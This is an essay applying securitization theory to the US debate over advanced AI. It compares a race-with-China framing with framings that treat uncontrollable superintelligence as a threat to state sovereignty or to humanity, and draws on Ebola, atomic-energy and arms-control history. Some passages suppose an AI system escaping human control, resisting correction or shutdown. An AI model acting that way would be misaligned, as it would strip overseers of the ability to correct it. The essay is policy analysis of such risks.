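# AI as a race against China or as a catastrophic threat: how two security framings compete

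## Securitization theory and the dispute over advanced AI

American officials and legislators hear two descriptions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). According to the first, the country that leads in AI will gain decisive economic and military power, so the United States must not lose that lead to China. According to the second, sufficiently capable systems could escape human control, and no state, including the United States and China, could then command them. Both concern the same technology and often the same few companies, but they support different policies. Fear of a Chinese lead is a reason to build faster, keep rules light and stop China from buying the best chips. If the fear is of uncontrollable systems, the United States has reason to slow down or stop and to want China to do the same, which probably means bargaining with China.

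Each description is a claim about survival, and the people who make these claims compete for the same audience. Securitization theory, a branch of international relations, deals with such claims. Securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat, one that endangers survival and so justifies measures outside normal politics. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998), is the standard statement of the theory. Their approach is usually called the Copenhagen School because Buzan and Wæver belonged to the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute.

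As Stritzel (2007) explains in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, the theory studies the effects of declaring something a threat, whether or not the declaration is true. The size of a harm is a poor guide to those effects. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, points out that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and war. The theory therefore cannot settle whether China or runaway AI is the greater danger, but it may help explain why only some warnings lead governments to act.

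### The parts of a security claim

Wæver built the theory on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some utterances, such as "I do" at a wedding, are actions. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) argued that a state representative who calls a development a matter of "security" is similarly doing something, namely claiming a special right to use whatever means will block it. The person or body that makes such a declaration is the *securitizing actor*, usually a minister, a government or some other member of an elite, because their word carries weight.

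The *referent object* is the thing that, according to the actor, faces the threat and deserves protection. Most often it is the state. The 1998 book also allows for an industry, a nation's identity, an animal species or the climate, and later work on macrosecuritization extends the idea to humanity. The remedy depends on the referent object. For example, an actor might propose tariffs to protect an industry or troops to protect a border. Speakers who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about what it endangers.

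For Wæver, a security claim takes precedence over everything else a government has to do because a security problem can undercut the political order itself. If the state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, its policies on schools and pensions no longer matter, so the threat has to come first. Two such claims cannot both come first when they concern the same technology and call for opposite remedies.

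The *audience* consists of those whose acceptance the securitizing actor needs. There may be several audiences, and they do not count equally. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, single out the "enabling audience", whose assent empowers someone to act. They cite Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but obtained Parliament's consent, and the invasion went ahead. For American AI policy the enabling audience is mainly the president, legislators and security officials, so changing minds in that much smaller group may matter more than winning a majority in an opinion poll. Pressure can also come from abroad. Eszterhai and Druhalóczki (2025), in *Securitisation and the Belt and Road Initiative*, describe how governments adopt a foreign account of a threat and rework it for their own purposes.

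An *emergency measure* is an action that normal rules would not allow and that is justified by appeal to the declared threat. A government order to halt the training of new AI systems would probably qualify, as would a crash programme that exempted AI laboratories from safety or environmental law. Advocates of speed and advocates of restraint can each ask for a different exception to ordinary politics.

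Stritzel quotes three "facilitating conditions" from the 1998 book that make a security claim more likely to succeed. The claim has to follow the grammar of security by speaking of survival, urgency and the need to act before anything else. The speaker needs a position of authority with the audience. And the alleged threat must have features that help the claim, or at least do not impede it. Wæver's earlier chapter helps explain this third condition. The field of security, he wrote, grew up around contests of will between states, in which one side tries to override the sovereignty of another. A rival government fits easily into that field, but environmental damage fits badly, however serious it is, because nobody intends it. An AI system that pursued its own goals would be neither a state nor a natural hazard, and it is not obvious which of the two a security official would think it resembled.

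*Desecuritization* means returning an issue to normal politics, where people argue, bargain and vote under ordinary rules. The Copenhagen School generally prefers this outcome, a preference that Vuori (2024) sums up in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* as "less security, more politics". Wæver's main example is détente, the easing of tension between the Cold War blocs. Western governments that pursued it tried to reassure the communist regimes of Eastern Europe, to give them less excuse to treat every contact with the West as a threat to their survival.

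American history gives some support for this preference. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, describes a long bipartisan tradition of winning support through fear. President Truman and Dean Acheson used fear to win funding for Greece, Türkiye and the Marshall Plan, but their emphasis on a worldwide communist threat also fed the Red Scare, whose targets came to include members of Truman's own administration. Desecuritizing AI, a third option that is easy to forget while the two security claims compete, would mean handling the technology roughly as governments handle medicines or aircraft.

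### One case from beginning to end: Ebola in 2014

The international response to Ebola in West Africa went through all these steps in about a year. On 2 September 2014 the international president of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, said that only military mobilisation would control the outbreak. *The political economy of expedience*, an article on the response in Sierra Leone, calls the statement uncharacteristic of the organisation. On 18 September the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, was the securitizing actor when he addressed the Security Council. He said that cases were doubling every three weeks, that the crisis had security dimensions and that it required action on a scale "unprecedented for an emergency" (United Nations, 2014, *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response*).

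The Council then adopted Resolution 2177, which declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. According to the Global Observatory, an online journal of international affairs, the Council had never before said this of a health issue. The formal referent object was international peace, but the resolution also named a more concrete one, the stability of the worst-affected countries, where the Council foresaw unrest and a worsening security climate. The audience was the Council and the wider UN membership, and it clearly accepted the claim. The vote was unanimous, and the American representative counted 130 co-sponsors, more than for any earlier resolution.

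The facilitating conditions were good. Ban held high office, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) spoke in support, and the disease was spreading visibly and frighteningly fast. Emergency measures came quickly. Ban set up the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, which the United Nations describes as its first emergency health mission. President Obama pledged 3,000 troops to Liberia, and by the end of the year Congress had agreed to $5.4 billion in emergency funding. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* records that this was more than the sum for any previous emerging infection.

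Desecuritization followed on 31 July 2015, when the mission closed and the WHO took over. The WHO described the mission as a temporary measure from the start. Ban announced the closure in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Closure of Ebola Emergency Response Mission*, but said the crisis was not yet over. Ending the emergency response before the danger had passed fits the theory well enough, because desecuritization is a change in how institutions handle a problem, and the problem may remain.

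Real cases are less tidy than the scheme, and two details of this one matter for AI. First, the sequence is hard to establish. Ban announced the mission when he opened the meeting, before the vote, and the American representative could already refer to a large relief effort her government had announced, so the resolution cannot simply have caused either. Second, a security claim does not always favour closure and force. Resolution 2177 called on states to lift their travel and border restrictions, because isolation was hurting the affected countries, and the United States, Russia and China all voted for it.

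### When has a claim succeeded?

Declaring a threat is only a *securitizing move*. To succeed, securitization needs the audience's acceptance and, on a stricter reading, action too. *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (Floyd, 2016) shows that the 1998 book is inconsistent on this point. Buzan and colleagues first say that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, as long as the argument for the threat resonates enough to make one legitimate. On the next page they list emergency action as a component of securitization, and a few pages later they say that the audience decides whether securitization succeeds.

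Floyd's solution is to look at what people in power do. On her account, securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone under the actor's orders then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat. She drops the requirement that an audience approve, and the action need not be extraordinary. The condition about justification helps exclude policies that a government would have adopted anyway. Floyd accepts that actors sometimes invoke a threat insincerely, for money or status, and still counts such cases as securitization if they act on it.

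She also separates moves from "securitizing requests". Pressure groups can use the language of security, but they cannot act on the threat themselves or order others to, so in her terms they are asking someone else to securitize. A computer scientist who warns Congress about AI is making a request, while a president who declares the same danger and gives orders is making a move. Both would be securitizing actors in the looser 1998 vocabulary, though only the president has the power to order a response.

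Whether a warning about AI has succeeded depends on which reading one adopts. If most American generals came to believe that AI could escape control, but nothing else changed, the warning would be at least a partial success on the looser reading and a failure on Floyd's stricter one. The looser reading seems better suited to measuring whether officials' opinions are changing, and Floyd's to judging whether policy has changed with them.

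### What the AI dispute is about

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research, planning and persuasion. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. This could happen even if the system were not conscious and hated no one. It is a different danger from misuse, in which an AI system does what a hostile government or a terrorist tells it to do. The difference is close to the centre of the dispute because calling AI a prize assumes that whoever builds it will control it, which people who fear loss of control doubt.

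A *pause* stops the development of more capable AI for a time, while *pacing* deliberately slows it. Neither requires switching off systems already in use. An official could reject a pause and accept pacing, so rejecting one of the calls for slower development in 2026 does not mean rejecting them all.

*Security elites* are serving and former defence, intelligence and diplomatic officials, military officers, and the experts who advise them. Wæver uses the phrase without defining it, but he says that in the 1980s these elites distrusted talk of non-military threats, which seemed to endanger the military's share of resources. After the old enemy disappeared in 1989, he says, many of them took up the environment, migration and drugs as security problems, partly to preserve their own relevance. What these elites accept as a threat can therefore change, partly because of institutional interest.

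Two claims about the dispute follow from this. The first is that the race framing, which presents AI as a contest and a Chinese lead as the threat to the nation, pushes aside demands for a pause. If the danger is that China develops advanced AI first, every month of delay adds to it, and a pause looks like a way to lose. But showing that officials talk about China and also reject pauses would not be enough to establish this claim. They might reject pauses because they doubt that AI could escape control or that anyone could verify a halt.

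The second claim is that the prospect of losing control of superintelligence could bring security elites into a coalition for restraint with the scientists and campaigners who already call for it. If security officials exist to protect sovereignty, meaning the state's power to govern and defend itself, then a system that no government can correct or shut down threatens what they protect. But officials must both accept the threat and conclude that the answer is to slow down. An official could accept the threat and decide instead that the United States should build superintelligence before anyone else, under military guard.

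## Three ways of presenting AI as a security threat

People who warn that AI could escape human control differ on what it endangers. Suppose a Senate committee hears three witnesses on a company's plan to train a far more capable system. A former Pentagon official testifies that Chinese laboratories are close behind and that the United States has to finish first. A retired general testifies that if nobody can shut the system down, the president will have lost the power to defend the country, just as if a foreign army had taken that power. A computer scientist testifies that the system could kill everyone, in China as well as in America.

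The general and the scientist fear the same event, but in securitization theory their claims differ because they have different referent objects, meaning the things said to be under threat. The general uses the *sovereignty framing*. Its referent object is the state, as in the official's *race framing*, but the threat is an uncontrollable system instead of China. The scientist uses the *humanity framing*, in which the threat is also an uncontrollable system but the referent object is humanity.

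| | Race framing | Sovereignty framing | Humanity framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | China builds the most powerful AI first | A superintelligence that no government can correct or shut down | The same superintelligence, as a danger to everyone |
| Referent object | The United States, sometimes with its allies | The state's power to govern and defend itself | All people, whatever their state |
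| Typical speaker | Officials, legislators, AI executives | Campaigners and experts who address officials, and some former officials | AI scientists and campaigners |
| Main audience | The president, Congress and security agencies | Security elites and legislators, in each state separately | The public and governments everywhere |
| Emergency measure | A crash programme, exemptions from ordinary rules, tighter chip controls | A halt to superintelligence at home, and action to stop it abroad | A worldwide pause or ban under joint supervision |
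| Place given to China | The rival that must not win | A rival that could also lose control, and has its own reason to stop | A fellow victim and a necessary partner |

In practice, speakers often combine these framings. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, presents superintelligence to lawmakers as a threat to both national and global security.

Of the three framings, the sovereignty framing leaves the most open about how to deal with China. An American halt would not protect American sovereignty if a Chinese laboratory then built a system that nobody could control, so China has to stop too. A treaty might achieve that, since the Chinese Communist Party, like the Pentagon, presumably does not want to lose power to a machine. Sabotage or the threat of attack might also achieve it, so officials can adopt this framing without becoming friendlier to China.

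### Claims larger than the state

The original theory largely neglected claims like the humanity framing. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) explains that the Copenhagen School had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. The School expected most securitization to happen there, because such groups easily come to see each other as threats and because claims about individuals or the whole world struggle to find an audience. Both reasons favour the race framing over the humanity framing.

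Buzan and Wæver then asked whether more securitization happened above the middle level than this suggested, and introduced the term *macrosecuritization* for securitization on a scale above the state, with a referent object such as humanity. Their four candidates were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "war on terror".

Vuori, who applies the idea to China, sets out four kinds of universal claim on which macrosecuritizations rest. Some speakers defend an ideology they offer to all people, as Marxists did, or the supposed superiority of one group, as the Nazis did. Others warn of a danger to an institution that all states share, such as sovereignty, or of a physical danger to humanity or the planet.

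The humanity framing presents AI as a physical danger. The sovereignty framing can concern one state or all of them. An American general who speaks only of the United States is making an ordinary national claim. But a claim that superintelligence would end any state's power to govern describes a threat to sovereignty as an institution, which makes it a macrosecuritization too. This broader claim may have an advantage, because each government could accept it out of self-interest. The race framing can also extend beyond the nation when speakers describe a contest between democracy and autocracy, which makes it resemble the Cold War.

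A macrosecuritization can rank smaller security claims beneath it. Vuori explains that during the Cold War, the struggle between the two camps overrode many other security concerns and, in Asia, overlaid the region's own rivalries. A macrosecuritization can also connect to smaller claims more loosely, grouping them and lending them weight without outranking them. For example, Kristensen and Mortensgaard show in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet* that the planetary threat of climate change shapes how people see the ice sheet as a threat, both locally and in distant parts of the world.

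An official can defeat a framing without rejecting it, by making it subordinate to another. The race framing could absorb worries about AI safety by treating an unreliable system mainly as a weakness that China could exploit. Safety research would then become part of winning, leaving no room for people who want to stop AI development. The catastrophe framing could also absorb the race. If officials put loss of control first, they would treat the race mostly as a cause of haste and accidents, and they might keep controls on chip exports as one way to slow everyone down.

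A government can usually act on a national security claim alone or with its allies. A macrosecuritization needs acceptance in several states because it generally concerns a problem that no single state can solve. According to Vuori, its success depends on allies, other great powers, the public at home and even the party that the speaker identifies as the threat. It must also mean something to societies with different histories. In Indonesia, Cold War anti-communism fitted local ideas about "bad elements" who worked against the social order. The war on terror did not take hold there in the same way, although its proponents also appealed to local traditions.

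Rivals may distrust the speaker as well. Vuori observes that claims about global security often obscure who is making them, which lets a narrow interest appear to be a moral cause. Beijing might therefore see an American call for a worldwide halt as an attempt to preserve an American lead. The political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears attributes the repeated failure of such claims to rivalry between great powers. But a state can favour a remedy without accepting the framing behind it. China calls for the abolition of nuclear weapons, yet Vuori looked for Chinese arguments that they physically threaten humanity and found none. Chinese leaders might likewise agree to limits on AI for their own reasons.

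The humanity framing carries little legal power, even within one country. Legal systems normally provide for national emergencies, which give officials extra powers. Vuori points out that an international declaration of a climate emergency recognises a danger and stresses its seriousness but does not empower officials in the same way. An American president who wanted to act for humanity's sake would probably have to use national security law, and so would have to present the danger as a threat to the United States.

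### Three predictions

If the race framing works as the theory suggests, officials who accept it will see a pause as surrender. Wæver, whom Vuori cites, compares securitization to raising a bet, because it turns an issue into a question of survival. A legislator debating industrial policy can weigh a six-month delay against some other benefit, but that is much harder when colleagues describe the delay as a gift to an enemy.

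The prediction applies mainly to a pause that binds only the United States. If both countries paused, the American lead would stay roughly the same, so officials who worry about the race should object much less, provided they can check that China complies. If they object just as strongly, something other than the race probably explains their view.

The theory also gives some reason to expect that the sovereignty framing will persuade officials whom the humanity framing does not. It addresses them at the middle level, where security claims most easily find an audience, and it concerns the state's sovereignty, which they have a duty to protect. The campaign against nuclear weapons is a partial precedent. Activists had long warned of the end of civilisation, but the "humanitarian initiative" that led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons spoke of human security instead, and Vuori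 judges that this more modest language was more effective. However, the smaller referent object in that case was people, not the state, and the initiative did not persuade the governments that mattered most, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

The sovereignty and humanity framings rest on the same technical claim, that people could lose control of a superintelligence. An official who regards this as science fiction has no more reason to worry about the state than about humanity. Changing the referent object from humanity to the state can therefore help only with officials who find the claim plausible but consider human extinction outside their responsibility.

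The best evidence would come from comparing officials who heard one version with similar officials who heard the other. A retired general's signature on an open letter is much weaker evidence, because the general may already have been worried.

The remaining prediction, less welcome to advocates of restraint, is that officials may accept that AI could escape control and then choose secrecy, state control or faster development instead of a pause. In Vuori's account, the war on terror shows that accepting a threat settles little about what follows. The United States convinced many people at home and abroad of the threat, but the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then revealed the limits of its power, and torture and surveillance damaged its reputation even among allies.

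There are institutional reasons to expect something similar with AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies securitization theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level across many fields. It distinguishes commercial systems from those that states build for military and intelligence purposes. Commercial developers have to satisfy regulators, customers and public opinion, while state programmes work in secret, answer to a chain of command and tolerate more risk in critical applications. So if officials took over AI development because it was dangerous, they might remove some of the outside checks on it.

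Max also expects technical cooperation on safety to coexist, perhaps indefinitely, with an arms race. The argument draws on the European Union's relations with Russia, where the gas trade continued while the security relationship collapsed. Engineers who regularly deal with each other learn concrete things about their counterparts, but little of this reaches leaders, who judge a distant rival through ideology and general images. The analogy lends the prediction only modest support, because Max does not report how state AI programmes have behaved. Some people do hold the combination of views Max describes. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, takes loss of control seriously and still calls for a government project to reach superintelligence first.

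The sovereignty framing is probably more prone to this outcome than the humanity framing because it makes the problem the responsibility of people whose job is to gain and keep a military advantage.

### Audience and context

Several objections to securitization theory affect how one should test these predictions. One is that the original theory has the audience do little more than accept or reject a claim. Thierry Balzacq gives it a larger role in his definition, quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, where the speaker uses metaphors, analogies, stereotypes and emotions that prompt the audience to build its own picture of how vulnerable the referent object is. *Agents without agency*, a synthesis of 32 empirical studies, similarly concludes that theorists should treat the audience as an active participant.

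This makes the effect of a framing harder to predict. An admiral who hears that superintelligence is like a nuclear weapon may conclude that governments should ban it, or that the United States needs to get it first. If Balzacq is right, the third prediction becomes more likely, because an active audience will tend to match a new danger to remedies it already knows.

Audiences also differ in what they expect. *‘Securitization’ revisited* discusses the work of Mark Salter, who separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings. An argument that satisfies computer scientists may have little influence in the Pentagon until an intelligence agency restates it as an assessment with a confidence level. Retired officers who endorse a pause may influence Congress, but they are not the enabling audience either, because their support does not authorise anything.

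Balzacq and others also stress context. Scholars disagree about whether the word "security" has power of its own or works only for particular speakers in particular circumstances. For AI, a serious accident or an unexpectedly strong Chinese model might influence officials more than any change of wording. People in the security field are also used to thinking about rival states, which gives the race framing an advantage however well its opponents write.

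The framings may still matter, but a change of opinion alone doesn't show that they caused it. If support for restraint rose after an accident, and rose equally among officials who had heard the sovereignty framing and those who had not, the rise should be attributed to the accident. Similarly, a fall in support for a pause just after a Chinese breakthrough may reflect the breakthrough rather than the race framing.

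### Threat or risk

Olaf Corry objects that not all security politics is about threats. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) distinguishes a threat, which directly causes harm (an army massing at the border), from a risk, which makes harm possible (dependence on a single foreign supplier of fuel). People who face a threat try to block or eliminate it. People who govern by risk take long-term precautions, using lasting programmes to make the thing they value less vulnerable and easier to govern. Corry calls the process of turning an issue into a risk "riskification" and argues that it has its own logic and dangers rather than being a weaker form of securitization.

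A superintelligent system about to escape would be a threat in Corry's sense, and the obvious response is to halt it. Poor testing, weak protection against theft and commercial haste are conditions that make an escape possible. An official who focuses on these conditions would be more likely to propose licences, inspections and compulsory reporting of accidents.

None of the three predictions covers the possibility that officials accept the danger and regulate AI instead of pausing or racing. Pacing probably fits this approach better than a pause, because a government can adjust the speed of development for as long as the risk lasts, while a pause is an exceptional measure that someone must eventually end.

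Agreement that something is a security problem may also hide disagreement about what kind of problem it is. In *European Energy Union?*, Judge and Maltby (2017) used Corry's distinction to compare how Britain and Poland spoke about the security of their gas supplies. Both governments had moved gas up their security agendas, but the British treated it as a risk and the Poles as a threat. Judge and Maltby link this difference partly to how each country governs energy, and conclude that it limits the prospects for a common European policy. A coalition of generals and AI scientists could run into the same difficulty, as could Washington and Beijing if both feared losing control of AI but one wanted an emergency halt and the other wanted permanent technical standards.

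Judge and Maltby also have reservations about the distinction. They think it treats risk as a single logic with fixed rules, although societies understand risk differently, and it leaves open whether a risk can grow into a threat. They still use the two categories as ideal types. That seems reasonable for AI too, provided one allows that a bad accident could turn a matter for regulators into an emergency within days.

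The two logics can appear in the same policy. Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, found that speakers on climate change often use apocalyptic language, but the usual result is piecemeal, technocratic management. They attribute this to the way the politics of apocalypse combines security and risk. If AI follows the same pattern, warnings of extinction may produce testing requirements and reports to Congress more often than a pause.

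### How to recognise success

The climate case also shows how hard it is to say whether a securitization has succeeded. Oels (2012) reports that, by the Copenhagen School's standard, the securitization of climate change failed because no extraordinary measures or undemocratic procedures followed. On Corry's account, the same record could show a different process, in which extraordinary measures were never the goal. A researcher could reach either conclusion about AI from the same laws and speeches.

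Looking for policy change, as some scholars suggest, solves only part of the problem, because policies change by degrees. *‘Securitization’ revisited* raises this difficulty about a study of trafficking in Central Asia. A rule that made companies wait a month before releasing a new model, for example, might count as either a small success for the sovereignty framing or ordinary product regulation.

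Vuori replies that "success" can mean either that the audience has given an issue the status of a security threat or that the resulting policy turns out well, and he separates the two. He also notes that researchers have mostly studied successful cases and seldom those in which somebody could have made a security claim but nobody did. A study of Washington that collected only striking statements about superintelligence would have this bias, because it would leave out the officials who heard the same warnings and said nothing.

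Even a securitization that passes Floyd's strict test might not slow AI or help the coalition for restraint. Suppose a president declared loss of control over AI a threat to American sovereignty and, for that reason, put the leading laboratories under military guard. The laboratories could still go on training larger systems.

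## Historical cases: when rival powers restrained a dangerous technology

Great powers have tried several times to limit a technology that seemed to endanger everyone, and have occasionally succeeded. Nathan Alexander Sears tried to explain why some attempts succeed and others fail in *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), a doctoral thesis he finished at the University of Toronto shortly before his death. He asked why states so often fail to find the will and resources to remove threats to human survival, even after credible people have warned them.

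### Sears's cases and his explanation

Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, quotes the definition on which the thesis rests. A macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to authority calls an issue an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralise the danger. A case therefore has to begin with such a warning, and its outcome depends on states' actions rather than their statements.

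Deogin lists ten cases in the thesis and describes four as at least partial successes. The right-hand column below adds the main response to each.

| Issue | Outcome | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Washington and Moscow turned down each other's plans in 1946 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partial success | Most states renounced them under a treaty of 1968 |
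| Biological weapons | Partial success | A convention of 1972 banned them |
| Ozone hole | Partial success | States phased out the chemicals responsible |
| Nuclear winter | Partial success | The superpowers began cutting their arsenals in the late 1980s |
| Global warming | Failure | A convention of 1992 set no binding cuts in emissions |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | No nuclear-armed state joined the treaty of 2017 |
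| Artificial intelligence | Failure so far | The great powers have agreed no binding limits |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Governments declared emergencies but took few emergency measures |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | States missed the targets they had set for 2020 |

Sears examined three of these closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. In the thesis's abstract, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sears argues that the outcome depends on the great powers because no world body has the authority to speak for humanity or the means to protect it. Within each power, the humanity framing of the danger, which calls for mutual restraint, competes with a national framing, which treats the technology as a defence against a rival.

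Which account prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power between states is, what domestic groups want and how much influence they have, and what political leaders believe about the threat. If these conditions favour the national account, leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger. They then keep or build the technology, the rival does the same, and no consensus forms. For AI, the theory would predict no consensus when Chinese power is rising quickly, companies and armed forces gain from competition, and the president thinks of AI mainly as something China might get first.

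Sears's theory is partly circular, which makes it look stronger than it is. Great powers that agree a threat requires extraordinary action have already done most of what Sears counts as success, so the link between consensus and success is not very informative. Any explanation has to come from the three conditions, and ten cases are a small sample for separating their effects, especially when four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate.

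Stephen Clare raises a different objection in a comment on Deogin's essay, which applies Sears's theory to AI. Clare argues that the essay treats the choice between the two accounts as a choice of narrative and neglects incentives. Leaders may talk about a rival because the rival would gain if they held back, in which case better rhetoric would change little. The objection applies less to Sears's theory, which includes the distribution of power among its three conditions, but it still matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to slow AI by reframing it.

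### The attempt to control atomic energy

The physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill about an atomic arms race in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, a year before the United States used the bomb. Scientists in the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, gave similar warnings in 1945. Bohr and these scientists proposed "international control", which meant placing atomic weapons and the science and materials behind them under an international organisation or a set of binding agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how this proposal became American policy within months of Hiroshima.

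Governments moved quickly at first to control atomic weapons. In November 1945, the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), this came well before any mass disarmament movement. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations commission on the subject, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946 in its first resolution. The resolution gave the commission the task of eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals (Global Governance Forum, 2024).

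The American plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official in the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the scientific thinking. In their March 1946 report, they reasoned that the same uranium and many of the same plants can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors visiting a national plant cannot be sure what its owner intends. They therefore proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safe activities to individual countries. A government that opened its own mine would be breaking the rules whatever it said the uranium was for, and other countries would have time to react. The United States would give up its monopoly in stages as the authority took over.

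President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch kept international ownership but added punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" ("quick" here means living). He was clearly using the humanity framing, while representing the only country that had the bomb.

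Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later. The Gromyko Plan reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and deal with controls afterwards. National governments would enforce the ban, and the veto would stay.

The two sides could not agree on who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and forgo a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Deogin considers this one of the main reasons for the failure. Under Gromyko's plan the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether Soviet laboratories were building new ones. Giving up the veto was a similar risk for Moscow, because the United States could then usually count on a majority in the United Nations and the Soviet Union's opponents would have been voting on its punishment.

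In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *The Time of Inconstancies* (2015), a Russian study of the period, argues that the American monopoly shaped every dispute over control from then on, and calls the contest a mutual exercise in bad judgement. The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the approach could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

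Truman was only half persuaded that humanity was in danger, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the research paper *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of such control by the middle of 1946. They think there were more than enough causes to produce the failure.

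This fits Sears's account well, since both governments feared each other more than they feared the bomb. But it does not show that the plan would have survived if the humanity framing had been more widely accepted. Even if both governments had believed the bomb threatened everyone, they could still have quarrelled over who should disarm first, because each would have worried that the other would cheat. The outcome also had so many causes that nobody can isolate the effect of the framing.

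The episode is more encouraging for a coalition with security officials than its ending suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe find that "realists", who see international politics in terms of power and national interest, can support radical schemes, and that their support may be crucial to turning such schemes into policy. They also warn that this support can be tenuous and cynical. People who back international control to protect their own country will want terms that protect it, and Baruch's terms protected the United States so thoroughly that the Soviet Union had little reason to accept them.

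Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer an explanation that gives rivalry a smaller role. They argue that the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that political life will go on indefinitely, so a warning that humanity's time may run out challenges the system itself. Governments respond by treating the danger as something humanity can live with forever, a pattern they find in both the atomic debates of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. If they are right, calmer relations between Washington and Beijing would help less than Sears's theory implies. There would also be a stronger case for proposals to limit one activity and leave sovereignty alone, which is roughly what the successful agreements of the following decades did.

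### Agreements that served both sides

The Biological Weapons Convention is the success that Sears studied most closely. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, President Nixon renounced them for the United States in November 1969, and states began signing the convention in April 1972, during the Cold War. Nixon warned publicly of global epidemics and harm to future generations, and states declared in the convention's preamble that they were acting "for the sake of all mankind". On this evidence, the humanity framing appears to have prevailed.

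The United States also had good military reasons to give these weapons up. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that people have long regarded biological weapons as indiscriminate because nobody can control them. A disease takes days to work, its spread depends on the wind, and it may infect the army that released it. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction was more useful to weaker countries than to a superpower. Nixon was giving up something of little value to the United States. Because the humanity framing and the national interest both supported his decision, the case doesn't show whether the humanity framing was necessary.

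The history of biological weapons contains an encouraging precedent for the sovereignty framing. Officers had practical reasons to distrust a weapon they could not control, apart from any concern for humanity. Officers today might distrust superintelligence for the same reason, but an AI system could be extremely useful until people lost control of it, and that could tempt them to use it in a way that anthrax never did.

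Missile defence is a better test, because national interest was the main reason for restraint. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute published in 2023, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks whether the limits on these defences are an excellent example of great powers agreeing and cooperating. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each site, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each.

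A government can have a reason to promise not to defend itself against missiles. If one superpower could shoot down most of the missiles its rival had left after a first strike, it might be tempted to attack, and the rival would build more missiles to get through the shield. Both would have spent heavily and be no safer. If both stayed vulnerable, each could rely on the threat of retaliation to deter the other.

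Soviet leaders did not believe this at first. When American officials made the argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, he rejected it and defended missile defence as moral. Belfield cites the political scientist Emanuel Adler, who traced how American experts developed the idea of arms control and how it spread to the Soviet side. Over about five years, persuasion changed what Soviet leaders saw as their own interest. The argument that persuaded them was mainly about each state's safety, which is closer to the sovereignty framing than to the humanity framing, though the treaty's preamble also mentions the danger of nuclear war to all mankind.

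Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from other countries. Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan, by contrast, as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

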